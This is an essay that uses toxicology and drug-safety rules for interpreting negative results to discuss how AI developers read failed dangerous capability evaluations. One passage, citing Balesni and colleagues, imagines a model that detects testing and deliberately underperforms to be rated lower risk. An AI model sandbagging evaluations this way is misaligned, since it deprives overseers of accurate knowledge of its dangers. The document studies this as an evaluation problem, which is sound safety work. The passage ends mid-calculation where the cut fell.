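# Negative findings in toxicology and drug safety testing as lessons for AI capability evaluation

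## What is a negative result in toxicology and in AI capability testing?

Toxicologists study how chemicals harm living things, and much of their work involves looking for harm and not finding it. A negative result is a test outcome in which the harm that the testers looked for did not appear, or did not differ reliably from what they saw in a comparison group. For example, a company might feed a new pesticide to rats for two years and find about as many tumours in the dosed rats as in the undosed ones.

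AI developers run dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon. The result is negative when the model fails the test. The developer then has to decide whether the model lacks the capability or the test was too weak to reveal it.

### Hazard, exposure and risk

Toxicologists distinguish between hazard and risk, which mean much the same thing in ordinary speech. A hazard is something with the potential to do harm, and risk is the likelihood that it does. *Hazard vs. Risk*, an explainer from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), gives the example of a shark in the sea, which is a hazard, while swimming with it is a risk. A hazard becomes a risk through exposure, which covers how much of it reaches people, how often and for how long. *About Risk Assessment*, from the US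 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), defines risk as the chance of harmful effects resulting from exposure.

For chemicals that may cause cancer at any dose, the agency's arithmetic comes down to one multiplication, which appears in EPA's *Conducting a Human Health Risk Assessment*:

Cancer risk = exposure × slope factor

The slope factor represents the hazard by measuring how steeply the chance of cancer rises with dose. If either the slope factor or the exposure is zero, so is the risk. A potent carcinogen in a drum that nobody opens poses almost no risk, and neither does a harmless powder that people eat by the spoonful. "We found no risk" can therefore mean either that the substance is harmless or that people aren't exposed to it. The difference matters because exposure can change later.

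This distinction applies fairly well to AI models. A dangerous capability is the hazard. Exposure is roughly a matter of who can use the model, how many of them want to do harm, and what safeguards could stop them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an industry body of leading AI developers, describes a similar way of estimating risk. Analysts start with uplift, which is how much more a person can accomplish with the model than without it. They then combine it with the number of potential attackers, the likelihood that those people pursue harmful goals, and their chance of success in real conditions.

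*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) similarly multiplies three probabilities: that the system can scheme, that it will if it can, and that an unacceptable outcome follows if it does. Scheming here means that an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. A developer who shows that the system lacks the ability makes what the paper calls an inability argument. If the first probability is close to zero, the other two hardly matter, and nobody needs to argue about who has access or how good the safeguards are. But then the safety case depends almost entirely on the negative result being right.

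### How researchers test a chemical or drug

Researchers test a new drug on cells and animals before they give it to people. *Pre-Clinical Research*, from an older handbook of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists the usual work: screening for genotoxicity (damage to genetic material), and studying how the body absorbs and metabolizes the drug, whether the metabolites are toxic, and how fast they leave the body. According to FDA's *Step 2*, these studies are usually not very large, but they must give detailed information on dosing and toxicity. The FDA requires laboratories to follow good laboratory practice, which sets minimum standards for staff, equipment, written protocols and reports.

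The classic cancer test is the animal bioassay, usually a two-year study of a substance in rats or mice. According to *CDER Streamlined Nonclinical Studies and Acceptable New Approach Methodologies (NAMs)*, an inventory from FDA's drug centre, a developer may now in some cases replace the two-year rat study with a reasoned assessment of all the other evidence, and the two-year mouse study with a six-month study in genetically modified mice.

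Before the first human trial, the developer sends its animal data to FDA, which has 30 days to let the trial begin or put it on hold. According to FDA's *Step 3*, phase 1 enrols 20 to 100 people for several months to find out how much of the drug they can tolerate. Phase 2 enrols up to several hundred patients and may last two years. Phase 3 enrols 300 to 3,000 patients for one to four years and yields most of the safety data. About 70% of the drugs that enter phase 1 get past it, as do 33% of those that enter phase 2 and 25–30% of those that enter phase 3. Only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human trials therefore get through all three phases. The rest include drugs that harm people and drugs that don't work.

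FDA's *Step 5* states that it is impossible to have complete information about a drug's safety at the time of approval. Testing therefore continues after approval through post-market surveillance, the collection and study of harm reports once a product is in use. FDA takes reports from doctors and manufacturers and is building a system that searches large databases of health records and insurance claims for signs of harm.

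Pesticides and pollutants seldom go through trials like phases 1 to 3, because giving people a suspected poison raises ethical problems. Instead, EPA explains, assessors rely on epidemiology or animal studies. Epidemiology observes real people, but often with poor information on how much they took in. Animal studies often use much higher doses than any person would encounter, so applying a negative result to people means extrapolating from high doses to low ones and from animals to humans.

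### How a dangerous capability evaluation works

An AI evaluation starts with a threat model, an account of how a harm might happen and what currently hinders it. Experts in the field usually help write it. For a biological weapon, they might say that most novices would get stuck on the laboratory work.

Testers then choose proxy tasks, because they can't ask a model to help build a real weapon and see whether it works. These tasks include questions about practical biology research, virology problems that require troubleshooting, and "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice computer system. Next, testers use prompting, tools, training and a computing budget to draw out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. Some developers keep a version of the model that refuses less often for this purpose, because a low score may only show that the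 model declined to answer, and a determined attacker would probably find a way around refusals.

The score means little without a baseline, such as the performance of human experts or an earlier model. The developer then compares the result with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its own policy requires stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

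A model can come out below the threshold for several reasons, and the Frontier Model Forum describes three common kinds of assessment that each lean on a different assumption:

- A relative capability assessment finds that a new model scores lower than one that the developer has already judged safe. This can take only days. It inherits any mistake in the earlier judgment.
- A bottleneck assessment finds that the model lacks a skill that an attacker would need. Experts may have picked the wrong skill, though. A model that is bad at thinking up new biological threats could still help with some other part of the job, and an attacker could pair two models, each of which makes up for the other's weakness.
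- A threat simulation has people attempt a large part of the attack, safely disguised, with and without the model, and compares how they do. It needs fewer assumptions about what the hard step is. The participants may be too few for a real difference to show, and the model might still help in a slightly different scenario. The organisers also remove some obstacles that a real attacker would face, since they provide the laboratory, the materials and a clear goal.

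The Forum writes that "negative assessment results should be interpreted cautiously" even for threat simulations, the most realistic of the three. The short timescale is another reason for caution. A bottleneck assessment takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, while a phase 3 drug trial takes one to four years. A longer test isn't always better, but two weeks gives evaluators little time to notice that the setup was wrong.

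### False negatives and power

A false negative is a negative result when the harm or capability is present. How often a study produces one depends on its power, the probability that it detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. *Replication of null results* gives the standard case, in which researchers who choose their sample size to get 80% power will miss the effect 20% of the time when it exists. Power depends on the size of the effect, so a rat study with 80% power to detect a tripling of tumours may have very little power to detect a 10% increase.

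Statisticians have complained for decades that people read too much into negative results. Douglas Altman and Martin Bland titled a 1995 paper "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", and the phrase became a mantra. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* explains that a result can fall short of statistical significance because there is no effect or because the study was too weak to detect a real one, and the significance test alone cannot distinguish between the two. *Negative and neutral results matter in abdominal wall surgery* reserves "inconclusive" for results too imprecise to show whether an important difference exists. Regulators who assess cancer studies have their own verdict categories for such results.

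Failing to find something can be evidence that it isn't there, so the mantra "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is too strong if taken literally. If you search a small room for an elephant and don't find one, you have excellent evidence that there is no elephant, but if you search a forest for a particular beetle for ten minutes and don't find it, you have almost no evidence that it is absent. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the search was to succeed if the thing was there, and this can be calculated.

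### A worked example

Suppose evaluators think a new model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous capability before they test it. Their test detects the capability in 90% of models that have it and wrongly flags 5% of models that don't. The test comes back negative.

Suppose evaluators test 1,000 models, 200 of which have the dangerous capability. The test misses 20 of those 200 and correctly clears 760 of the other 800. That makes 780 negative results, of which 20 are false, so the probability that a model with a negative result is dangerous is 20/780, or about 2.6%. If the test instead catches only half of the dangerous models, it misses 100 and still clears 760, and the probability is 100/860, or about 11.6%. Evaluators learn a lot from a negative result on the first test, because it lowers the probability of danger from 20% to 2.6%. A negative result on the second test lowers it only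 to 11.6%, which is still a high risk if the danger is a biological weapon.

The general tool is the likelihood ratio: how probable a result is if the danger is present, divided by how probable it is if the danger is absent. For a negative result, *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* describes a scale from 0, which excludes the disease, to 1, which has no diagnostic value. The calculation, which *How Much Overtesting Is Needed to Safely Exclude a Diagnosis?* sets out for blood clots in the lung, has three steps:

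1. Turn the starting probability into odds. Here 0.20/0.80 = 0.25.
2. Multiply by the likelihood ratio. For the better test this is 0.10/0.95 ≈ 0.105, which gives odds of about 0.026.
3. Turn the odds back into a probability: 0.026/1.026 ≈ 2.6%.

With the same 20% starting point and 5% false positives, the answer for other tests looks like this.

| Dangerous cases the test catches | Likelihood ratio of a negative | Probability of danger after a negative |
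|---|---|---|
| 96% | 0.04 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 2.6% |
| 70% | 0.32 | 7.3% |
| 50% | 0.53 | 11.6% |
| 5% | 1.00 | 20.0% |

In the bottom row, the test flags dangerous and harmless models equally often, so the evaluators learn nothing from a negative result. This is pure absence of evidence. Evidence of absence has no sharp threshold, but statisticians have a convention for it. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* uses the Bayes factor, which equals the likelihood ratio in a simple case like this one, and counts a value below one third as evidence of absence. By that standard, a test with 5% false positives has to catch at least about 68% of dangerous cases, which the 90% test does and the 50% test doesn't.

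False positives barely matter here. If the two tests never raised a false alarm, the probabilities after a negative result would be 2.4% and 11.1% instead of 2.6% and 11.6%. The starting probability matters much more. Evaluators who start at 50% are still at 9.5% after a negative result from the better test. Doctors who want to rule out a blood clot can do the calculation in reverse, starting from the share of missed cases they will tolerate. AI evaluators who started at 20% and would tolerate 1% would need the test in the top row.

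A developer can partly make up for a weak test by running several. If the tests' errors are independent, the likelihood ratios multiply, and four negatives from 50% tests are stronger evidence than one negative from the 90% test. But several biology quizzes that all leave out laboratory work will tend to miss the same models, so the fourth negative may add almost nothing to the first.

The catch rate is the hardest number to get. Evaluators who think their test is equally likely to have a catch rate of 90% or 50% should use 70%, which leaves a 7.3% chance that a negative result is wrong. Much of the disagreement over a negative result comes from different estimates of the catch rate.

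### What is different about testing a model

A developer that finds no dangerous capability in an AI model must make the same inference as a toxicologist whose rat study finds no harm, but the two are testing different kinds of things. According to EPA, the relation between dose and harm depends on the agent, the kind of harm, and the animal or person exposed. A molecule therefore has no single toxicity value, but its properties are fixed. A stable compound stored for ten years will have the same effect on a rat as it would have had at the start.

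A model's measured ability depends on how people use it. The same model performs differently with and without internet access, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may lack a skill with today's tools but show it with tools released later. The Forum therefore suggests that developers may treat results as valid for a limited time. In the worked example, the 90% catch rate applies only to the tools used and the date of the test, and it could fall to 50% a year later even if the model hasn't changed.

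Unlike a chemical, a model might also detect that it is being tested. Balesni and colleagues imagine a system with very dangerous hacking abilities that deliberately underperforms, leading its developers to rate it as medium risk. The test would then work worst on the models that evaluators most need to catch. Toxicologists never had to plan for a substance that deliberately hid its toxicity, and it is an open question how many of their rules for interpreting negative results still hold when a model might hide its abilities.

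## When do regulators read a negative cancer study as evidence of safety?

Millstone and Dawson (2019) describe the standard cancer study in *EFSA's toxicological assessment of aspartame*. Researchers divide rats or mice into four groups, each with 50 males and 50 females. One group gets a low dose of the substance, one a medium dose and one a high dose, while the control group gets none. After two years (or 18 months for some strains of mice), the researchers kill the surviving animals, and pathologists look for tumours in their tissues.

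Old rats get tumours even without the test substance, so the researchers compare the dosed groups with the controls. An increase is more convincing if it gets larger with the dose. If there is no increase, the result is negative, although a study can easily miss a cancer that occurs in one animal in a hundred when each group has only 50 animals. Regulators then decide what they can say about the substance, using standard wording.

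### What the National Toxicology Program and EPA write

The US government runs many of these studies itself. The National Toxicology Program's *Definition of Carcinogenicity Results* lists five verdicts for them: clear evidence of carcinogenic activity, some evidence, equivocal evidence, no evidence, and inadequate study. The programme judges male rats, female rats, male mice and female mice separately, so one chemical can receive four different verdicts.

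"No evidence" means the experiment showed no increase in tumours related to the chemical. "Inadequate study" means the experiment was too flawed to be used as evidence either that the chemical causes cancer or that it doesn't. For example, if an infection kills most of the rats in the first year, few will live long enough to develop tumours, so a low tumour count means almost nothing. Someone who only counted tumours would still record a negative. The programme's only labels were positive, equivocal and negative until it adopted the five verdicts in 1983. Researchers then reclassified about 200 of its old reports.

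The National Toxicology Program warns that a negative result ("no evidence") doesn't necessarily mean a chemical isn't a carcinogen, because each experiment covers a limited set of conditions.

EPA has a harder job, because it has to reach a conclusion about the chemical and about people. Under EPA's *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005), assessors choose among five descriptions, and only one of them is reassuring: "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans". EPA reserves it for robust data and gives four examples of what could support it:

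- Well-designed and well-conducted studies find no carcinogenic effect in both sexes of at least two suitable species, and no other data suggest one.
- Extensive experiments show that the substance causes cancer in animals only in ways that don't apply to humans.
- Convincing evidence shows that the substance is unlikely to cause cancer by a particular route, such as swallowing it.
- Convincing evidence shows that it is unlikely to cause cancer below a particular dose.

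EPA puts a chemical whose negative results fall short of this standard under "inadequate information", the same category it uses for a chemical nobody has tested. If the only study of a chemical is a negative one in male rats, the National Toxicology Program could write "no evidence" and EPA "inadequate information". Both would be right, because the Program is judging the experiment while EPA is judging how much is known about the chemical.

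EPA also limits "not likely" to the circumstances that the data cover. For example, a substance might cause tumours only where it first touches the body. If animals that inhale it develop these tumours, and adequate oral tests show no tumours, EPA can call it likely to be carcinogenic by inhalation and not likely to be carcinogenic by mouth.

Regulators treat positive and negative results from weak studies differently. A positive result from a study with limited power or design can still count as "suggestive evidence" if other evidence supports it, while a negative result from an equally limited study counts as inadequate information. This difference mostly follows from likelihood ratios, though it may look unfair to manufacturers. A positive result from the 50% test in the earlier worked example would multiply the odds of danger by ten, while a negative one would only cut them roughly in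 half.

That arithmetic requires a catch rate, and EPA doesn't claim to have one. It attaches no probabilities to its descriptions, because the data behind cancer assessments generally aren't enough to calculate the probability that a substance is a carcinogen. Toxicologists have far more experience with rodent studies than AI evaluators have with models, so a precise probability that a model is safe deserves some suspicion. For studies that find nothing, EPA does suggest calculating an upper bound on the risk, which indicates how large a risk the study was able to detect.

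### Why IARC dropped "probably not carcinogenic"

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, convenes outside scientists to review the evidence on suspected causes of cancer, such as chemicals, viruses and occupations. They follow the criteria in IARC's amended preamble (IARC, 2019) and grade the evidence from humans, animals and biological mechanisms separately. For human and animal evidence, the strongest grade for negative findings is "evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity".

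This grade is very hard to reach for evidence from human studies. Several high-quality studies must cover the full range of known human exposure and consistently show no association with cancer at any level. Reviewers must have ruled out bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. The results must also have narrow confidence intervals, with an upper limit below or close to a relative risk of 1, which means that exposed people get cancer as often as everyone else. An estimate of 1.0 with an interval from 0.95 to 1.05 would probably qualify. The same estimate with an interval from 0.5 to 2.0 wouldn't, because exposure could still double the risk.

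For animals, IARC asks for well-conducted studies in both sexes of at least two species, much as EPA does. Both versions of the grade apply only to the kinds of cancer, conditions and levels of exposure that the studies covered. IARC adds that nobody can ever exclude a very small risk.

The reviewers then classify the agent as Group 1 if it causes cancer in humans, Group 2A if it probably does, and Group 2B if it possibly does. Almost everything else goes into Group 3, "not classifiable". Group 3 therefore includes both agents with strong negative results and agents that hardly anyone has studied, and IARC states that placement in it is not a finding of safety.

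Until 2019 there was also a Group 4, for agents that are "probably not carcinogenic to humans". Its only agent was caprolactam, which is used to make nylon. IARC's *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019) recommended merging Group 4 into Group 3 for three reasons. First, the public misunderstood Group 4. Second, IARC reviews an agent only if people encounter it and there is already some evidence or suspicion that it causes cancer, so there are almost always some data that point to a hazard. Third, to conclude from human studies that an agent poses no hazard, reviewers would have to be sure that the studies had adequately captured every susceptible population, circumstance of exposure and type of cancer, which the advisory group considered nearly impossible.

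A manufacturer could object that this system can classify a chemical as harmful but never as safe. If no amount of negative evidence can move a chemical out of the group that includes unstudied ones, a company has less reason to pay for a good study.

This objection has some force. IARC's way of selecting agents explains why Group 4 was nearly empty, but a nearly empty category does little harm. The argument about certainty would also count against EPA's "not likely", and EPA addresses it by stating the conditions to which its conclusion applies. IARC could have kept Group 4 on the same terms. Instead, it lets reviewers add a sentence that calls an agent well studied and without evidence of carcinogenic activity. They may do this when both the human and the animal evidence suggest a lack of carcinogenicity, or when the animal evidence does and strong negative mechanistic evidence supports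 it. This is only a partial substitute, because the sentence is optional and people who look only at the list of groups will miss it.

The selection argument does affect how to read a negative result. IARC reviews agents it already suspects of causing cancer, so the calculation starts with a high probability that the agent is carcinogenic. The same clean study therefore leaves more doubt about an agent on IARC's list than about a chemical picked at random. AI developers are in a similar position when they test a model that is more capable than any they have tested before.

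The advisory group also asked reviewers to consider how informative each study is, which includes how likely it is to detect an association if one exists. A study needs enough people, enough difference in exposure between them, and enough time for the cancer to appear. Researchers who follow factory workers for five years can miss a cancer that takes twenty years to develop, even if the study has no other flaws.

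### Accepting a prediction in place of a rat study

Drug regulators now sometimes accept a prediction that a rat cancer study would be negative in place of the study itself. They do so under guidance from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), a body in which regulators and drug companies agree on common testing rules. Since 1997, its guideline S1B had recommended long-term cancer studies in rats and mice for most drugs that patients take for six months or more.

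Earlier research had suggested that the results of many of the rat studies were predictable. Researchers checked 182 drug-company compounds for three warning signs: worrying tissue changes in shorter rat studies, hormonal effects, and genetic toxicity. When all three were absent, the two-year rat study was negative 82% of the time. But the researchers used finished studies, and patterns found in old data often fail on new data.

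Regulators therefore tried the method on studies whose results nobody knew yet (Bourcier, McGovern and colleagues, 2024, *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study*). Each company predicted in writing what its rat study would find and whether the study would add anything. It had to do this before the study was 18 months old (a limit later cut to 14) and without looking at interim results. Regulators from the US, Europe and Japan, and later Canada and Switzerland, then made their own predictions without knowing which company or drug was involved. When a rat study ended, they judged its outcome without first seeing the prediction. Companies submitted 49 predictions. Regulators excluded one because it contained interim data, and three others never got a final study report, which left 45.

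The regulators read 24 of the 45 rat studies as negative, 13 as positive and 8 as equivocal. The sponsoring companies, which had a commercial interest in the outcome, read 31 of the same studies as negative and 14 as positive. They read seven of the regulators' eight equivocal studies as negative. This does not necessarily mean that the companies slanted their results. In an equivocal study, the dosed animals had more tumours but the link to treatment was unclear, for example because the answer depended on the choice of statistical test.

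The predictions were fairly accurate. At least one regulator judged 12 drugs highly unlikely to cause tumours in either rats or humans. Nine of these had a negative rat study, two had an equivocal one and one had a positive one. That is a positive rate of 8%, compared with 29% overall (13 of 45). The sample is very small, so the 95% confidence interval around the 8% runs from nearly zero to 38%.

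The one positive was a drug for heart muscle disease and irregular heartbeats. It caused uterine cancer in rats at about twice the exposure the company expected in patients. A six-month rat study had already shown heavier uteruses, but this wasn't treated as a sign of cancer in the prediction. Bourcier and colleagues conclude that a change in the weight of reproductive organs may indicate a hormonal disturbance, and therefore a potential cancer risk, even when the tissue looks normal under a microscope.

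Companies were also more willing than regulators to skip the study. In seven cases the company thought the rat study would add nothing and every regulator disagreed. Four of those studies were negative and three were positive or equivocal, so the regulators' caution had some value.

In 12 of the 45 cases, or about 27%, the company and all the regulators agreed that the study would add nothing. On the strength of this, ICH published an addendum to its guideline in August 2022, known as S1B(R1). A company that wants to omit the rat study must now make its case from several kinds of evidence:

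- what scientists know about the drug's biological target, including cancer results for similar drugs
- whether the drug or its main human metabolites also act on other targets
- tissue changes in shorter toxicity studies
- hormonal effects
- genetic toxicity
- effects on the immune system

If one of these raises a concern, the company can run further experiments to explain it. Several unexplained concerns are harder to resolve, and the company may have to do the rat study after all.

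The companies chose which drugs to submit, so the sample may contain more easy cases than usual. Predictions were also checked against results in rats, which are an imperfect guide to people. Even so, the regulators had a record of correct and incorrect predictions before they let anyone skip a test.

### Did EFSA accept weak negative studies of aspartame?

These rules work only if regulators hold negative studies to the same standard as positive ones. Millstone and Dawson accuse EFSA of failing to do so with the sweetener aspartame.

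In December 2013, an EFSA panel re-evaluated aspartame and saw no safety concern at current intakes or at the existing limit of 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Millstone and Dawson went through the 154 studies in the main toxicology section of the panel's report. By their count, the panel treated as reliable 62 of the 81 studies that found no harm, but none of the 73 that indicated possible harm.

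EFSA rejects the charge and gives different numbers. Millstone and Dawson (2020), in *Why did EFSA not reduce its ADI for aspartame*, report that EFSA counted 51 of 78 negative studies (65%) and 21 of 37 positive ones (57%) as reliable, a modest difference. EFSA also says it judged older studies case by case, on their design and reporting.

The two sides disagree on how many positive studies there were. Millstone and Dawson published a list showing how they classified each study. They complain that EFSA supplied no such list, so outsiders can't check its figures. They also ask why, if EFSA considered 21 studies of harm reliable, it didn't lower the limit or recommend a ban. EFSA had partly answered this in a 2014 letter, saying that the harm in such studies typically appeared at doses above the no-effect level. That level was 4,000 milligrams per kilogram a day, a hundred times the permitted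 intake, so a panel could accept those studies and keep the limit unchanged. But Millstone and Dawson found only five studies that fit this description, and without EFSA's list it is hard to say who is right.

The lopsided count alone doesn't prove bias. If aspartame is harmless, the positive studies are false alarms, and a careful panel would find something wrong with most of them. Millstone and Dawson accept that the right numbers depend partly on whether aspartame is safe.

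Their better evidence is about Searle's own early tests. They say that at least 15 of these were badly run and misleadingly reported. In a test of one of aspartame's breakdown products, the records show an animal alive in week 88, dead from week 92 to week 104, alive again in week 108 and dead in week 112. Two reviews in the 1970s concluded that the discrepancies were too small to change the results, but an FDA toxicologist who worked on one of the reviews later said that her team had been told not to comment on whether any study was valid.

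Thirteen of the 15 studies tested aspartame itself. According to Millstone and Dawson, EFSA's panel treated five of them as reliable negatives, six as unreliable positives and two as unreliable negatives. If the records were as bad as the critics claim, all 13 studies were "inadequate" in the National Toxicology Program's sense, and none should count for or against aspartame's safety. If the records were good enough, the panel needed specific reasons for trusting the five negatives and dismissing the six positives. The panel may have had such reasons, but it would need a study-by-study list to show them.

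A similar argument surrounds a 2005 study by the Ramazzini Institute in Italy, which used 1,800 rats and six dose levels and let the animals live past the usual two years. It found more tumours at higher doses. Several official bodies discounted it, partly because many of the old rats had respiratory infections and partly because the tumour rates fell within the range seen in control groups in past studies. Millstone and Dawson reply that the control rats had about as many infections as the dosed ones, so infections can't explain an increase with dose. Using more animals and letting them live longer should make a study more sensitive, but it can also make the results harder to interpret, since old rats have more diseases. A panel may reasonably be cautious about such a study, but then it should be at least as cautious about a smaller, poorly documented study that finds no effect.

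### Do AI model reports make these distinctions?

Many AI developers publish the results of their dangerous capability evaluations in a model report, also called a system card, when they release a model. A low score there could mean that the test didn't find the capability, was too flawed to find it, or ruled it out under stated conditions.

Readers often can't tell which of these applies. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, note that a low score may reflect the model's limits, poor elicitation or safeguards that affected its performance, and that reports may not make clear which. Some reports have given results only for a model with its safeguards on. If the model scored badly because it refused to answer, the score is very weak evidence about what the developer wanted to know, like a negative cancer result from rats that died in the first year.

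STREAM is a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria, and its designers consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The developer should state the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active and the elicitation techniques used. The report should also explain what evidence would show its conclusions to be wrong, and describe any notable disagreements over how to interpret the results. Describing these disagreements would be useful because interpretations can differ, as they did when drug companies counted 31 negative results where regulators counted 24.

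The criterion closest to the cancer agencies' wording concerns scores that "rule in" or "rule out" a capability. For full credit, a developer must give the score ranges that would do either, justify them briefly and say whether it chose them before or after the test. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which human novices score 60%. A model that scores below 60% very probably can't give expert help in a real laboratory, because the test is much easier than the real task. A score of 60% or more is only minor evidence of danger, and the model then needs further testing.

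The reasoning behind a rule-out threshold resembles the reasoning behind giving rats high doses. If a large dose causes no tumours, a small one probably won't either. Similarly, if a model fails an easy test, it would probably fail a hard one. This inference fails if the model had the ability to pass the easy test but refused, was given a badly written prompt, or underperformed on purpose. A rule-out threshold is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that the model performed as well as it could.

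IARC's demand for narrow confidence intervals applies well to AI evaluations. Suppose the troubleshooting test has 48 questions and the model gets 26 right, which is 54%. This is below the threshold, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 68%, so the model might do as well as the novices on a longer test. If the developer required the upper end of the interval to be below 60%, as IARC's rule would suggest, the model could get at most about 22 questions right and still meet the requirement. Developers who follow STREAM report their uncertainty, so a reader could do this calculation even if the developer hadn't.

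STREAM judges only the quality of the reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues state explicitly that a report can meet their standard even if its evaluations are highly flawed. Readers get enough information to notice the flaws but have to judge the test for themselves. The National Toxicology Program instead labels the result itself "inadequate study", so that readers don't mistake it for a negative.

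AI developers could adopt the same practice without new science:

| Verdict | Closest wording for a cancer study | What a model report would need to state |
|---|---|---|
| Not found | "No evidence" | The score, and that it is too weak to rule the capability out |
| Test inadequate | "Inadequate study" | What went wrong, and that the score counts for neither side |
| Ruled out under stated conditions | "Not likely to be carcinogenic" by a given route or dose | A threshold chosen in advance, with the model version, tools, elicitation and safeguards tested |

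Many developers would dislike the middle row, because using it means announcing that they spent time and money on a test that proved nothing. But it is the row most likely to prevent a serious mistake, because a developer who can choose only "found" or "not found" will tend to record a broken test as "not found".

The two-species requirement is harder to apply to AI evaluation. Rats and mice react differently to some chemicals, so a carcinogen that doesn't cause tumors in one species may cause them in the other. Two similar biology quizzes don't provide this protection, but a quiz and a trial with people in a laboratory come closer.

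The aspartame dispute suggests another check. When a test unexpectedly shows a dangerous capability, engineers will rightly look hard for a bug, but they may not look as hard when a test shows no such capability. A developer could publish how many positive and negative results it discarded, with the reason for each, so that outsiders could see whether it had applied the same standard to both.

Developers who want to skip a test because a new model resembles an older one that passed could copy the ICH study. They would write down a prediction for each new model, run the full test anyway, and have someone outside the company score the result without seeing the prediction. After a few dozen models, they would know how often models they expected to pass had failed. The regulators took about seven years to collect 45 cases, and AI models change so quickly that a record built on old ones might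 no longer apply by the time it was long enough to use.

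## How common a harm can a clean test miss?

Suppose a developer predicts that 45 new models will all lack a dangerous capability, then tests them and finds that every prediction was right. Such predictions could still be wrong about one time in 15. This figure comes from a simple rule for tests that find no failures. The rule applies equally to animal studies, drug trials and AI evaluations.

### The rule of three

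Suppose a chemical gives cancer to a fraction p of the animals that receive it. Each animal then escapes with probability 1 − p. If the animals are independent of each other, the probability that all n of them escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the harder it becomes to put a clean result down to luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at the rate that would produce a clean result only 5% of the time:

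(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this rule to doctors in a 1983 paper, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" In 1995, surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded them of the rule that year in "Probability of Adverse Events That Have Not Yet Occurred" and recommended it for series of more than 30 patients.

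| Clean result | Rule of three | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50 animals, no tumours | 6% | 5.8% |
| 520 prompts, no harmful answers | 0.58% | 0.57% |
| 3,000 patients, no cases of a side effect | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If none of 50 animals develops a tumour, the 95% upper bound on the tumour rate is about 6%, because at a true rate of 6%, a group that size would stay free of tumours a little under 5% of the time. The chance that the true rate is below 6% isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how likely a high rate was before the test.

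*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* criticises using the upper bound out of caution, because this can backfire when the bound informs a decision. For example, a surgeon who has lost none of 50 patients with a new operation might compare the 6% bound with the old operation's known death rate of 2% and stick with the old one, even if everything else known about the new one suggests that it is safer. The bound is roughly the highest plausible death rate, and is usually a poor estimate of the actual rate. The paper recommends including existing knowledge in the calculation. AI evaluators have less of that knowledge than surgeons do, so they have more reason to report the bound.

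### How many patients take a drug before approval

ICH, which wrote the guideline on rat studies, also has one on how many people should take a drug before regulators approve it. That guideline, *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (European Medicines Agency, 1995), covers drugs for long-term treatment of conditions that aren't life-threatening. The rule of three shows how common a harm its minimum numbers can rule out.

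| Patients | Length of treatment | Highest rate a clean result allows |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,500 in total | Any, including short | 0.2% |
| 300–600 | Six months | 0.5–1% |
| 100 | One year | 3% |

The 3% figure comes from the guideline, which also states that trials aren't expected to characterise side effects that occur in fewer than one patient in 1,000. A side effect that affects one in 1,000 patients has about a 22% chance of not appearing at all in a group of 1,500, and if it appears once, doctors may well take it for a coincidence. If a million people then take the drug, about 1,000 will be harmed.

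Many drugs are approved after testing in fewer patients than this. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) covers 498 medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023. The median number of people studied was 1,787 for ordinary medicines and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. If a harm appears in none of 333 people, its true rate could still be as high as 0.9%.

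Bouwman and colleagues found that 54% of ordinary medicines for chronic use met the six-month recommendation. In *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*, Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues (2013) had reported 82% for 2000 to 2010. Much of the apparent fall may come from missing data. In the newer study, 57 of the 154 medicines had no published six-month figure, and the study seems to have counted these as failures, whereas the older study counted such medicines as compliant.

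Duijnhoven and colleagues think too few patients are treated long term in any case, and would prefer 1,000 to 1,500. This would cut the one-year bound from 3% to between 0.2% and 0.3%. They accept that larger trials before approval could delay new drugs and that studies after approval may suit some of these questions better.

The rule of three also covers only the easy case, in which the harm never happens without the drug. In trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, about 36 in every 10,000 patients in the control groups had a heart attack, and the drug appeared to raise the odds by 43%. Duijnhoven and colleagues calculate that a trial would need about 30,000 patients in each group to reliably detect an increase of that size.

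### The power of a cancer study in 50 animals

Toxicologists have the same problem with tumours. In *Scientific Considerations for Evaluating Cancer Bioassays Conducted by the Ramazzini Institute*, Gift, Caldwell and colleagues (2013) name the Fisher exact test as a common way to compare treated animals with controls. The test gives the probability of finding at least the observed number of the tumours in the treated group if the chemical had no effect.

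Suppose there are 50 treated animals and 50 controls, and five animals get tumours, all of them treated. If the chemical is harmless, each tumour was about equally likely to fall in either group, so the probability that all five fell in the treated group is

50/100 × 49/99 × 48/98 × 47/97 × 46/96 ≈ 2.8%

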